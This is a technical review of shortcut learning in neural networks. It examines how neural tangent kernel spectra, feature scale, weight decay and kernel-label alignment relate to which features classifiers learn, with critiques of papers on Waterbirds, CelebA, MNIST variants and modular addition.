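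The tests on photographs changed other properties besides scale. In Waterbirds, the researchers fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much more than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey improved accuracy on these images.

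The network clearly used the background, but removing parts of the background also removes information, and enlarging the bird reveals more of its detail. These changes are closer to signal scaling than to a unit change, so even a classifier unaffected by units could respond to them. The effect also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with all its layers frozen except the final linear layer, which was trained on the new task.

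### How the ReLU kernel responds to scale

The theory in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* tries to explain the bias with the kernel of a very wide two-layer network. For ReLU units it uses

K(x, x′) = |x| |x′| h(u), where h(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π

and u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. (This is the kernel for training the output weights alone. Training the hidden layer as well adds u(π − arccos u)/π to h.)

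Multiplying the entire input by a constant changes every kernel value by the same factor and keeps the angles between inputs the same, but multiplying only one feature changes those angles. The table gives h for two inputs of the form (±B, ±1) that differ in the sign of one feature, where B is the size of the first feature and h is scaled so that identical inputs score 1.

| Size of the first feature (B) | Only the first feature differs | Only the second feature differs |
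|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

At B = 10, a training step that corrects the output on one input has nearly the same effect on an input that differs only in the second feature. The network needs much more training to produce different outputs for such inputs. They also tend to be similar when measured by the ordinary dot product.

### The spectra in the limit of no noise

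Hermann and colleagues find the eigenfunctions exactly by letting the noise shrink towards zero, so that the data collapse onto two points, one for each class. Feature i has amplification aᵢ and signal size sᵢ = aᵢμᵢ, so the two points are s and −s, where s = (s₁, s₂).

Theorem 1 says that the linear kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue, |s|², with eigenfunction s · x/|s|². For the ReLU kernel, they replace h(u) with the quadratic 0.265(1 + u)², the closest fit of that form between −1 and 1. Theorem 2 says that this kernel has two nonzero eigenvalues, both equal to 0.53|s|². Their eigenfunctions are

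φ₁(x) = |x|(1 + u²)/(2|s|) and φ₂(x) = s · x/|s|²,

where u is now the cosine of the angle between x and s. The function φ₂ is the linear one again. The new function, φ₁, takes the same value at x and −x, so it can't tell the classes apart.

Both eigenvalues depend only on the total |s|², so neither corresponds to one of the two features. The argument about feature scale must therefore be based on something other than the spectrum.

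### The sensitivity theorems

Instead, the paper measures how the learned function would change if one feature were rescaled. With the labels coded as 0 and 1, the function is f = ½(φ₁ + φ₂). The paper then multiplies feature i by bᵢ, which moves the class centre to s′ = (b₁s₁, b₂s₂), and recomputes the two coefficients while keeping the eigenfunctions fixed. The alignment γ is the normalized inner product of the old and new functions, so it equals 1 if they differ only by a constant factor. The sensitivity ζᵢ is the m-th derivative of γ with respect to bᵢ, taken at b₁ = b₂ = 1.

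Theorem 3 says that all these derivatives are zero in a linear network. Theorem 4 says that in a ReLU network |ζ₁| and |ζ₂| are equal for every m up to 8 and first differ at the ninth derivative, where

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (s₁s₂)⁸ (s₁² − s₂²)/|s|¹⁸.

The sign of (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) gives the direction of the bias. It is positive when the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger amplification, which is always the case when the features are equally predictive and differ in size. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the theorem predicts a bias towards the shortcut once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's.

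It is possible to see where the ninth derivative comes from. Let c be the cosine of the angle between s and s′. The new coefficients on φ₁ and φ₂ are in the ratio (1 + c²) : 2c, so the alignment is

γ = (1 + c)²/√(2(1 + 6c² + c⁴)).

For a small angle θ in radians, this is approximately 1 − θ⁸/512. To first order, a small change in either feature turns s by the same angle, so the eighth derivatives are equal and the derivatives first differ at the ninth order.

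### Why the proof explains little of the measured bias

The effect in Theorem 4 is too small to account for biases like 0.53. If two features have equal signals and one doubles, the class centre turns by 18 degrees and γ falls from 1 to 0.9999998. Even if that feature grew without limit, γ would stay above 0.999.

The direction of the effect also depends on how one measures a change in scale. Suppose the first feature's signal is twice the second's. Doubling the first turns the centre by about 13 degrees and doubling the second turns it by about 18, so the function changes more when the smaller feature grows. Halving the larger feature, however, changes the function more than halving the smaller one. The difference in Theorem 4 disappears if one differentiates with respect to the logarithms of b₁ and b₂, because the angle depends only on the ratio b₁/b₂ and the two derivatives therefore have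 equal size at every order.

The bias also disappears if the labels are −1 and +1, as the paper describes them. The label times φ₁ then averages to zero, because φ₁ takes the same value in both classes. Only the linear function φ₂ remains, and the ReLU network becomes as insensitive as the linear one. The bias in the theorem therefore comes from the part of the function that fits the average label of ½.

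When the features carry independent noise, a linear network's reliance on each feature at the population optimum doesn't depend on the features' units, but Theorem 3 doesn't prove this. The theorem leaves out noise, which makes the two features fully redundant, so even a linear network relies mostly on the larger one. The sensitivity measure doesn't detect this because a network with one eigenfunction can only change by a constant factor, which the normalization removes.

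Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting 50 training points per class with the exact h and a small amount of noise. The directions of the bias followed the same trend as in the theory. But the check shows only the sign of the difference, and it also used labels of 0 and 1. The support for their claim that nonlinear networks inevitably have a shortcut bias therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

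### Shortcuts that are simpler instead of larger

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) studied features that differ in complexity by training nonlinear networks on collages of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR image. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone, and its accuracy on the CIFAR part was no better than chance (10%). Replacing ReLU with activation functions learned for the purpose shifted the reliance towards either part, so the preference depends on the activation function. The experiment didn't vary the scale of the two parts.

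*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result about training and does not assume a fixed kernel. Every input coordinate is +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate is a shortcut that equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is an error rate, not an eigenvalue. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on fresh batches with cross-entropy loss.

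Early in training, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal grow at a similar rate but from a much smaller initial push. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, the XOR signal almost stops growing, much as in gradient starvation. If λ is small compared with 1/log d, where d is the number of input dimensions, the trained network is right on almost every example where the shortcut holds and wrong on almost every example where it fails. The same amount of training would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

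The outcome can change when the shortcut fails more often. For a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the shortcut's weight settles at √g, where g = log((1 − λ)/λ). The XOR weight keeps growing from its starting size w₀ at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)g, and it overtakes the shortcut's weight after a time of log(√g/w₀)/R. With w₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these times, in units of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

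| Shortcut's accuracy | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.396 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 99.9% | 0.014 | 571 |

In simulations of whole networks with a large enough λ, some neurons learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups of examples correctly. A feature can therefore remain encoded in the weights after it stops determining the network's decisions.

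In this work, "strength" means how often the shortcut matches the label, and the size of the features never varies. The second-moment matrix is the identity, so a linear kernel would give all coordinates the same eigenvalue. The shortcut's early advantage comes entirely from being linear while the signal is quadratic. Changing the feature scale might offset that advantage. If the approximation of Karkada and colleagues carries over to ±1 data, doubling x₁ and x₂ would multiply the eigenvalue of the XOR pattern by about 16 and leave the shortcut's almost unchanged.

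## Does the kernel measured after training reveal the features in use?

Outside the lazy regime, the kernel becomes more aligned with the function the network is learning. Its top eigenvectors therefore usually contain much more of the output after training than before, and they can help locate the features in use. But an eigenvalue's size is a poor measure of how much the network uses a feature. In a deep linear network that starts from small weights, training raises the eigenvalue of the direction in use, relative to the others, by a factor equal to the number of layers. So a feature the network ignores can still have the largest eigenvalue if its values are large enough.

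### Early evidence that kernels align with the labels

Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce the Mona Lisa at 10,000 sampled points, given each point's position. Almost from the start of training, the top 20 of the kernel's 10,000 eigenvectors contained about 90% of the target's squared length, and the top 200 contained about 98%. Deeper networks aligned more strongly, while extra width made little difference. Throughout training, the network's output stayed within the span of a few hundred top eigenvectors.

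Their experiment also gives a reason not to treat the size of an eigenvalue as a direct measure of feature use. Each time they lowered the learning rate η, the eigenvalues grew faster, and the largest one levelled off only near 2/η. A step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the error grows if λ is above 2/η. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so the top eigenvalue can rise even if the network keeps using the same features. After each drop in the learning rate, the target also spread over more of the top eigenvectors.

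Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, trained a two-layer ReLU network outside the lazy regime on data where the label depends only on the first input coordinate. In this stripe model, every coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, and the label is −1 when the first coordinate is inside a band of values and +1 when it is outside. The network's first-layer weights on the first coordinate grew relative to the others by a factor proportional to √N, where N is the number of training examples.

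Before training, the labels' projection onto the kernel's first ten eigenvectors was not concentrated on any one of them. After training, most of it was on the first. Paccolat and colleagues found a similar change in a 16-layer convolutional network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even, although in that network the second eigenvector also had a sizeable share.

### The final kernel of a deep linear network

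For linear networks, Atanasov and colleagues derived what the kernel looks like after training from small initial weights. Write a network with L layers as

f(x) = w_L · (W_{L−1} … W₂W₁x).

Gradient flow keeps the difference between WₗWₗᵀ and Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. If the initial weights are tiny, this difference starts close to zero and stays there, so neighbouring layers have nearly the same singular values and their directions match. The last layer is a single vector and has only one singular value. Every other layer must therefore be close to a matrix of rank one,

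Wₗ = u rₗ₊₁rₗᵀ,

where each r is a vector of unit length and u is the same in all layers. Writing β̂ for r₁, the network's output is u^L (β̂ · x), so β̂ is the direction of its overall weight vector.

The kernel is a sum of one term per layer. The gradient with respect to the first layer is u^(L−1) r₂xᵀ, which contains the whole input, and the dot product of two such gradients is u^(2L−2) x · x′. For any later layer, the input has already passed through W₁, which keeps only β̂ · x. Each of these L − 1 layers therefore adds u^(2L−2) (β̂ · x)(β̂ · x′). With C = u^(2L−2), the total is

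K(x, x′) = C [x · x′ + (L − 1)(β̂ · x)(β̂ · x′)].

If β̂ · x has mean square m and is uncorrelated with the rest of the input, it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue CLm. A perpendicular direction with mean square m′, also uncorrelated with the others, has eigenvalue Cm′. Training has therefore multiplied the eigenvalue of the used direction by only a factor of L relative to the others.

### An ignored feature with the largest eigenvalue

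In one example, a two-layer linear network receives two uncorrelated features with mean zero, where x₁ has mean square 1 and x₂ has mean square 3. The label equals x₁ and has no connection with x₂. With unlimited data, the network converges to f(x) = x₁, so the weight, contribution, output share and interventional effect of x₂ are all zero.

The final kernel is C(2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′). Its eigenvalues are 2C for x₁ and 3C for x₂, so the ignored feature, x₂, has the larger one. With two layers, the ignored feature has the larger eigenvalue whenever its mean square is more than twice that of the used feature. The table gives the used feature's eigenvalue divided by the ignored feature's.

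| Mean square of the ignored feature | Before training | After training, 2 layers | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Adding layers helps the used feature rank above the ignored one, but the effect grows slowly. If the ignored feature's values are ten times as large as the used feature's, as in the last row, the used feature ranks higher only in a network with more than 100 layers.

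The kernel describes how the output would respond to a change in the parameters. The gradient with respect to a first-layer weight contains the input that the weight multiplies, even if the weight is zero. A large eigenvalue on x₂ means the network could quickly learn to use x₂ if the labels depended on it.

When a network uses several features, the boost from training follows their weights instead of their contributions. In the earlier example, length (A) and score (B) contribute 0.6 and 0.3 to the output. With length in centimetres, their weights are 0.15 and 0.3, so β̂ is (0.45, 0.89) and points mostly towards the score. Since β̂ now mixes the two features, neither is exactly an eigenfunction, but it is still possible to measure the kernel's strength along each one. Scale the feature to a mean square of 1, call it φ, and average φ(x)K(x, x′)φ(x′) over independent x and x′. For an eigenfunction,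 this is the eigenvalue. For uncorrelated features in a deep linear network, it is

Cm(1 + (L − 1)β̂ⱼ²),

where m is the feature's mean square and β̂ⱼ is its entry in β̂. With two layers, and leaving out C, the strengths are as follows.

| | A, in centimetres | B | A, in metres | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 1 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| After training | 19.2 | 1.8 | 0.0032 | 1.0004 |

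In centimetres, training adds 80% to the strength along the score and 20% to the strength along the length, although the length contributes twice as much to the output. In metres, nearly all of the increase is along the length, but the kernel remains about 300 times stronger along the score. The two versions of the network make identical predictions. The kernel therefore still depends on the units after training.

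The answer also depends on when we measure the kernel. Atanasov and colleagues show that if the inputs have unequal variances, the first layer initially grows along the average of yx and later turns towards β̂. With length in centimetres, the average of yx is (2.4, 0.3), which points almost entirely towards the length. The extra term in the kernel therefore emphasizes the length early in training and the score at the end.

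The same problem should arise in nonlinear networks. Split the input of the stripe model into the coordinate p, which determines the label, and the remaining coordinates q. Paccolat and colleagues show that once the output has lost all dependence on q, the kernel takes the form

K(x, x′) = K₁(p, p′) + K₂(p, p′)(q · q′).

The second term comes from the gradients of the first-layer weights, as in the linear case. It gives nonzero eigenvalues to patterns equal to a function of p times one of the ignored coordinates. If q were c times larger and the network still learned to ignore it, these eigenvalues would grow by a factor of c². The top eigenvector did track the label in Paccolat and colleagues' experiments, but they gave every coordinate the same variance, so the experiments don't test this case.

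### Regression with the final kernel

One can test whether the final kernel describes a trained network by using it for kernel regression and comparing the predictions with the network's. Atanasov and colleagues found that the two should agree under a condition they call silent alignment. The kernel must finish aligning with the labels while it is still small and the loss has barely changed, and after that it must grow only in overall size. All the learning then takes place with a kernel of fixed shape, so the network makes the same predictions as regression with the final kernel.

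They proved this for two-layer linear networks with small initial weights and whitened data (inputs transformed to have equal variance in every direction). If s is the length of the target weight vector and σ is the scale of the initial weights, the kernel aligns after a time of about 1/s, but the loss starts to fall only after about log(s/σ²)/s. For s = 1 and σ = 0.01, these times are about 1 and 9. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of 0s and 1s, the kernel aligned at around time 50 and the loss began to fall at around 300. Kernel regression matched the network's predictions well with the final kernel but not with the initial one.

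Whitening removes the differences in scale that matter here. When Atanasov and colleagues trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 images that were not fully whitened, the kernel kept changing direction as the loss fell, and the final kernel matched the trained network less closely. It still predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did.

Paccolat and colleagues compared accuracy instead of individual predictions. They froze the kernel at the end of training and trained with it on fresh data. On both the stripe model and MNIST, this kernel did about as well as the network, and slightly better with the largest training sets. On MNIST, ten times as much data cut the network's error to roughly a third, compared with half for the initial kernel.

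But a good match doesn't show that large eigenvalues belong to the features in use. In the two-feature example, x₂ has the largest eigenvalue, yet regression with the final kernel returns exactly f(x) = x₁ because the labels have no component along x₂. Atanasov and colleagues show that for these linear networks, regression with the kernel from any point in training gives the final function. Projecting the network's output onto the final kernel's eigenvectors is a better way to find the features in use, because it gives the output share, which is zero for x₂ whatever its eigenvalue.

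### Modular addition

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the final kernel can recover features in networks whose solutions researchers already understand. One network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 28 modulo 29, which means outputting the remainder of their sum after division by 29. It had 512 hidden units, each of which squares its input, and trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It reached 100% accuracy on these pairs well before its test accuracy on the other pairs jumped from 0% to 100%, at around epoch 90. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

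The trained network represents numbers as waves. A hidden unit with frequency k computes cos(θa + φ₁) + cos(θb + φ₂), where θ = 2πk/29 and the phases φ₁ and φ₂ vary from unit to unit, and then squares the sum. The square contains the product of the two cosines, which equals a wave in a + b plus a wave in a − b:

2 cos(θa + φ₁) cos(θb + φ₂) = cos(θ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(θ(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The output weights have phases that match φ₁ + φ₂. When the output layer adds up the hidden units, the waves in a + b reinforce each other, while the waves in a − b have random phases and mostly cancel.

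After training, the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, each ending in a sharp drop that Lin calls a cliff. The group with the larger eigenvalues contained the waves in a alone and in b alone, with a sine and a cosine for each number at each of 14 frequencies (2 × 2 × 14 = 56). The other group contained, approximately, the waves in a + b and a − b. The individual eigenvectors mixed these waves, and single waves appeared only after Lin rotated the eigenvectors within each group, sorting them by smoothness. The eigenspaces therefore matched the features much better than the individual eigenvectors did.

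The eigenvalues revealed less about which features the network used. The group for a alone and b alone was already there at initialization. Each number has its own 0-or-1 input, so two pairs have a dot product of zero unless they share a number. This and the symmetry of the task are enough to produce the waves.

The waves in a − b are close to a natural example of an ignored feature with a large eigenvalue. They mostly cancel in the output, yet they belong to the same group as the waves in a + b. The output layer's part of the kernel is the dot product of the hidden activations, where both kinds of wave have the same amplitude. The a − b waves cancel only when the output weights combine those activations.

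Changes in the eigenvalues were informative, though. The cliff for a + b and a − b was absent before grokking and appeared as test accuracy rose. The first version of Lin's paper reports that the eigenvectors began aligning with these waves well before the jump in test accuracy and continued afterward. The revised version of May 2026 reports that the overlap rises fastest near the onset of grokking.

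Lin repeated the analysis on small Transformers, which learned only a few of the possible frequencies. This time each kernel covered only one layer's parameters. The table shows, for four random seeds, how much of the output-layer kernel's leading eigenspace overlapped with the a + b waves at the learned frequencies.

| Test accuracy | Frequencies learned | Overlap with the a + b waves |
|---|---|---|
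| 100% | 2 | 98.5% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 80.1% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 71.0% |
| 67.0% | 4 | 54.5% |

The overlap with control features was only about 3%. There were only four runs, but the overlap fell as test accuracy fell, as expected if the eigenspace reflects what the network has learned.

The order of the eigenvalues was less consistent. In the output layer's kernel, the waves in a + b came first, followed by those in a or b alone. The order was reversed in the kernel for the layer just before the output layer. Both kernels come from the same network, so a feature's rank depends on which parameters the kernel covers.

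The formula for the output layer explains part of this. The layer's kernel is the dot product of the activations that enter it, and does not include the layer's own weights. A direction with large activations therefore has a large eigenvalue even if the output weights have no component along it.

### A language model and the toy models of superposition

Lin also applied the method to Google's small language model Gemma-3-270M, using passages from simple children's stories. The features were 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as being a noun or a past-tense verb. For each property, Lin compared the kernel direction that best detected it with the best direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. The score was the probability that a direction ranks a random example with the property above a random one without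 it, so 0.5 is chance.

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties in the main experiment, and in 36 of 41 comparisons on three other samples of text, where its average advantage was about 0.03. In one of these samples, the kernel scored 0.98 and PCA scored 0.89 for infinitive verbs, but both scored 0.89 for punctuation.

These results suggest that the kernel finds somewhat better detectors than PCA. They don't show that Gemma uses the directions to predict the next word, and Lin describes the evidence as correlational. Lin also selected the best direction for each property after seeing the labels, so the comparison doesn't test whether the model uses directions with larger eigenvalues more.

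The strongest evidence that eigenvalue size reflects a feature's use comes from the first version of the paper, which studied toy models of superposition. These small networks compress 50 features into 10 or 40 hidden units, in the cases shown, and then try to reconstruct them. The eigenvalues dropped sharply at two points. One drop came after 50 eigenvalues, the total number of features, and the other separated the features that the network could reconstruct from those it could not. In this case, larger eigenvalues did go with greater use.

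However, the ranking among the 50 features depended partly on how Lin chose to rescale the kernel. The loss gave each feature only 80% of the importance of the one before, and the rescaling accounted for this. With the full correction, which differs by a factor of about 56,000 between the first and last features, the top eigenvectors showed mainly the important features. With a weaker correction, which differs by a factor of about 27, they lined up almost one-to-one with all 50.

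All the features in the toy models had the same range and frequency, and the waves in modular addition all come from inputs of 0 and 1. None of Lin's experiments changes a feature's scale while keeping its information the same, so they don't show whether we can use an eigenvalue to distinguish a useful feature from one that is merely large.

### Weight decay and task-aligned kernel strength

One might expect weight decay to solve this problem, because it shrinks weights that don't help fit the labels. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) analyze how weight decay changes the kernel after a network has fitted its training data. They assume squared error and a network without biases, whose output is multiplied by c^D when all its parameters are multiplied by c, with D = 2 for a two-layer ReLU network.

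Let ν be the rate of weight decay, and let r be the residuals, as before. Weight decay constantly pulls the outputs towards zero at a rate of Dν, so the residuals follow

dr/dt = −(K + Dν)r + Dνy.

If K stays fixed, the network eventually learns a fraction Λ/(Λ + Dν) of an eigenvector pattern with eigenvalue Λ, as in the ridge formula.

In a network with a changing kernel, the part left unlearned goes on to reshape the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow a single pattern in a two-layer network. Now let r and y be the components of the residual and the label along this pattern, and let Λ be the kernel's strength along it. Then, approximately,

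dr/dt = −(Λ + 2ν)r + 2νy and dΛ/dt = αr − 2νΛ,

where α is a positive constant that measures how much correcting an error strengthens the kernel in the same direction. Weight decay thus has two opposite effects on Λ. It shrinks the whole kernel at a rate of 2ν, but it also leaves a residual that makes the kernel grow along patterns in the labels. The two balance at

Λ* = −ν + √(ν² + αy).

The residual settles quickly, while Λ takes a time of order 1/ν. When weight decay is weak, the delay before generalization, in training steps, should therefore be proportional to 1/(ην). Suppose that αy = 1 and that the network generalizes once Λ rises from near zero to 0.8. If the residual adjusts instantly, the equations give these values.

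| Weight decay ν | Final strength Λ* | Fraction of the pattern learned | Time until Λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 98% | 27 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 82% | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.820 | 67% | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.744 | 55% | never |

More weight decay speeds up generalization at first, then slows it down, and above ν = 0.225 prevents it.

Pracher and colleagues tested these predictions on modular addition. In a network trained modulo 97, the kernel's wave structure kept sharpening between 3,000 and 20,000 steps, although training accuracy had been high for much of that time. They then trained 7,560 two-layer networks modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. The time to generalize scaled as 1/(ην), and the boundaries between memorizing, generalizing and failing to fit had the predicted shapes. A smaller set of 1,890 Transformers gave similar results, even though Transformers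 don't satisfy the scaling assumption.

The evidence for the timing is strong, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues fitted the boundary curves to the results and did not measure Λ in these networks. They also point out that linear models with fixed features show the same 1/(ην) delay, so the delay alone can't show that a changing kernel causes it.

Weight decay does not always remove the large eigenvalues of ignored features. For a pattern that is absent from the labels, y = 0 and the equations give Λ* = 0, but this result fails in the two-layer linear example. With weight decay, the network converges to f(x) = (1 − ν)x₁, and the eigenvalues become 2(1 − ν) for the used feature and 3(1 − ν) for the ignored one. At ν = 0.1 they are 1.8 and 2.7, so the ignored feature still has the larger eigenvalue, by the same ratio as without weight decay.

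The equations don't capture this because they treat each pattern separately. In the linear network, the residual along x₁ keeps the output-layer weights from decaying to zero, and these weights strengthen the kernel along every input direction, including x₂. Weight decay removes any initial weight on x₂ from the network's function, but the eigenvalue of x₂ also depends on the output-layer weights, which the network needs for x₁.

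## Does kernel alignment predict which shortcut an image classifier uses?

A labelling's alignment with the kernel is a reasonable guide to what an image classifier learns early, but there is little evidence that it predicts which shortcut the classifier relies on after training. Lim and colleagues found that shortcut labels aligned more closely with the kernel than the true labels did in four image datasets, but class imbalance could explain almost all of the difference in the two photographic ones. The difference was largest on Colored-MNIST, yet the trained network mostly relied on the digits' shapes rather than their colours, which were the shortcut.

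### The alignment score

Let K be the N × N kernel matrix for a sample of images, and let g be a list of +1 and −1 labels for them. These can be the true labels or labels that follow a shortcut, such as +1 for every image without a patch. The kernel-label alignment is

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (|g|² |K|) = Σᵢ (Λᵢ/|K|) (vᵢ · g/|g|)²,

where Λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The score is high when most of the labelling lies along the top eigenvectors, and it reaches 1 when K is a multiple of ggᵀ. Lim and colleagues call it "availability", the term that Hermann and colleagues use for how easily a network can extract a feature.

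Suppose four images have a patch feature of ±2 and a shape feature of ±1, with one image for each combination. With the kernel x · x′, the kernel matrix K has eigenvalues of 16 for the patch labels and 4 for the shape labels, so its Frobenius norm is |K| = √(16² + 4²) = 16.5. The alignment is 16/16.5 = 0.97 for the patch and 4/16.5 = 0.24 for the shape. If the patch feature is ±0.5 instead, the two scores swap. But if the true labels follow the shape, a linear network trained with squared error converges in both cases to the same function, which ignores the patch.

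The score is closer to a measure of learning speed. If g were the training labels and the outputs started at zero, the squared error would initially fall at a rate proportional to gᵀKg. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score, computed from the last layer's kernel, to track how quickly that layer can learn the labels from the current representation.

### Alignment gaps in four datasets

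Lim and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units on Colored-MNIST and Patched-MNIST, and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The losses were cross-entropy, squared error, and cross-entropy with the output penalty of spectral decoupling. The CelebA task is to tell blonde people from others, and most blonde people in the data are women.

For each network, they computed the empirical NTK on 500 randomly chosen training images and compared how well the shortcut labels and the true labels aligned with it. The table shows the shortcut labels' alignment minus the true labels' alignment after 1,000 training steps, with the mean and spread over five runs.

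| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.073 ± 0.022 |
| Patched-MNIST | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.018 ± 0.006 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |

All twelve averages are positive, but for Waterbirds with cross-entropy the reported spread is three times the mean. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one run had a negative gap, because five non-negative gaps with this mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.034. The spread could also be a misprint for 0.0045, since all the other entries have four decimal places. A misprint would fit Lim and colleagues' statement that the shortcut's alignment was consistently higher.

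The measurements also come from different stages of training. At the batch sizes used, 1,000 steps are about 17 passes through the MNIST data and 27 through Waterbirds, but less than one through CelebA, where training lasted 130 passes.

The MNIST results are the easiest to interpret, because the shortcut labels come directly from the colour or the patch and differ from the true labels on 5% of training images. They also show how early reliance on the shortcut differs from final reliance. After training on Colored-MNIST, the network classified about 92% of test images correctly, compared with over 98% for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. Colour agrees with the true label on half of the test images, so a network with 92% accuracy can agree with colour on at most 58% of them. The shortcut reduced accuracy, but the trained network's predictions matched the true labels better than the colour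 labels, even though the colour labels had higher kernel alignment.

### How the researchers chose the shortcut labels

For the photographs, Lim and colleagues derived the shortcut labels from the network's predictions. They grouped the test images by true label and shortcut, then gave each group the label that the network predicted for most of its images. The results for Waterbirds follow.

| Group | Predicted to be waterbirds | True label | Shortcut label |
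|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 92.7% | +1 | +1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 47.2% | +1 | −1 |
| Landbirds on water | 24.0% | −1 | −1 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.6% | −1 | −1 |

The shortcut labelling is therefore "waterbird on water" rather than "water background". It differs from the true labels only for waterbirds on land, because the network recognized slightly fewer than half of them. If that share had been three percentage points higher, the shortcut labels would have been identical to the true ones.

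Lim and colleagues report that the network's predictions matched the shortcut labels on about 83% of Waterbirds test images and the true labels on about 82%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. They take this as a sign that shortcut features dominated the output. But the shortcut labels follow the majority prediction in every group, so they would match the predictions at least as often as the true labels do, whatever the network had learned.

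The group results are more informative. The network predicted "waterbird" more often on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds, by 45 percentage points for images of waterbirds and 23 points for images of landbirds. It also predicted "waterbird" more often for waterbirds than for landbirds, by 69 points on water and 47 points on land. This compares different images, so it isn't a strict intervention, but it suggests that the network used the background and relied even more on the bird. With the group sizes of the standard test set, the predictions match the true label on about 84% of images and the background on about 64%.

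The two labellings are also nearly the same on the training data, where Lim and colleagues measured alignment. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 in CelebA show blonde men. A sample of 500 images contains on average about six waterbirds on land or four blonde men, and the whole alignment gap depends on these few images.

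### The majority class as a shortcut

Lim and colleagues report one case where the score failed. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining, so that it would rely more on the background. Labels for "waterbird on water" and labels based on the background alone both matched the test predictions better than the true labels did, and the background labels eventually matched best. Yet the background labels had lower alignment than the true labels throughout training.

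Lim and colleagues' explanation is that the network first learned another shortcut, calling every image a landbird, because most training images are of landbirds. The true labels and the "waterbird on water" labels both contain more −1s than the background labels, so they are closer to a labelling that is −1 (landbird) everywhere. Lim and colleagues suspect that the network later came to rely on the background instead because it agrees with the true label on 95% of training images, whereas always answering "landbird" is right on only about 78%. They conclude that the score can miss a shortcut that the network learns after a stronger one.

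Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence for the early phase of this account in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They found that networks begin by giving every input nearly the same output, which reflects how common each label is. They proved this for deep linear networks with bias terms and observed it in convolutional networks. It can also happen without bias terms if the inputs are similar enough, which matters here because Lim and colleagues removed the bias from the last layer.

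The case where every entry of K is the same shows how much a constant pattern can affect the score. The alignment of any labelling is then the square of its average label, so the training group counts for Waterbirds give the following scores.

| Labelling | Share labelled +1 | Alignment with a constant kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.313 |
| True label | 23.2% | 0.287 |
| Water background | 25.9% | 0.233 |

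A constant kernel contains no information about the images, yet it gives the same order that Lim and colleagues found on the altered dataset. It also gives a gap of 0.026 between the "waterbird on water" labels and the true labels, while the measured gaps on the original Waterbirds were 0.015 to 0.018. On CelebA it gives 0.024, and the measured gaps were 0.016 to 0.026. The measured spreads are also similar to what random sampling would produce, since variation in the number of waterbirds on land in a sample of 500 would give this gap a standard deviation of about 0.010.

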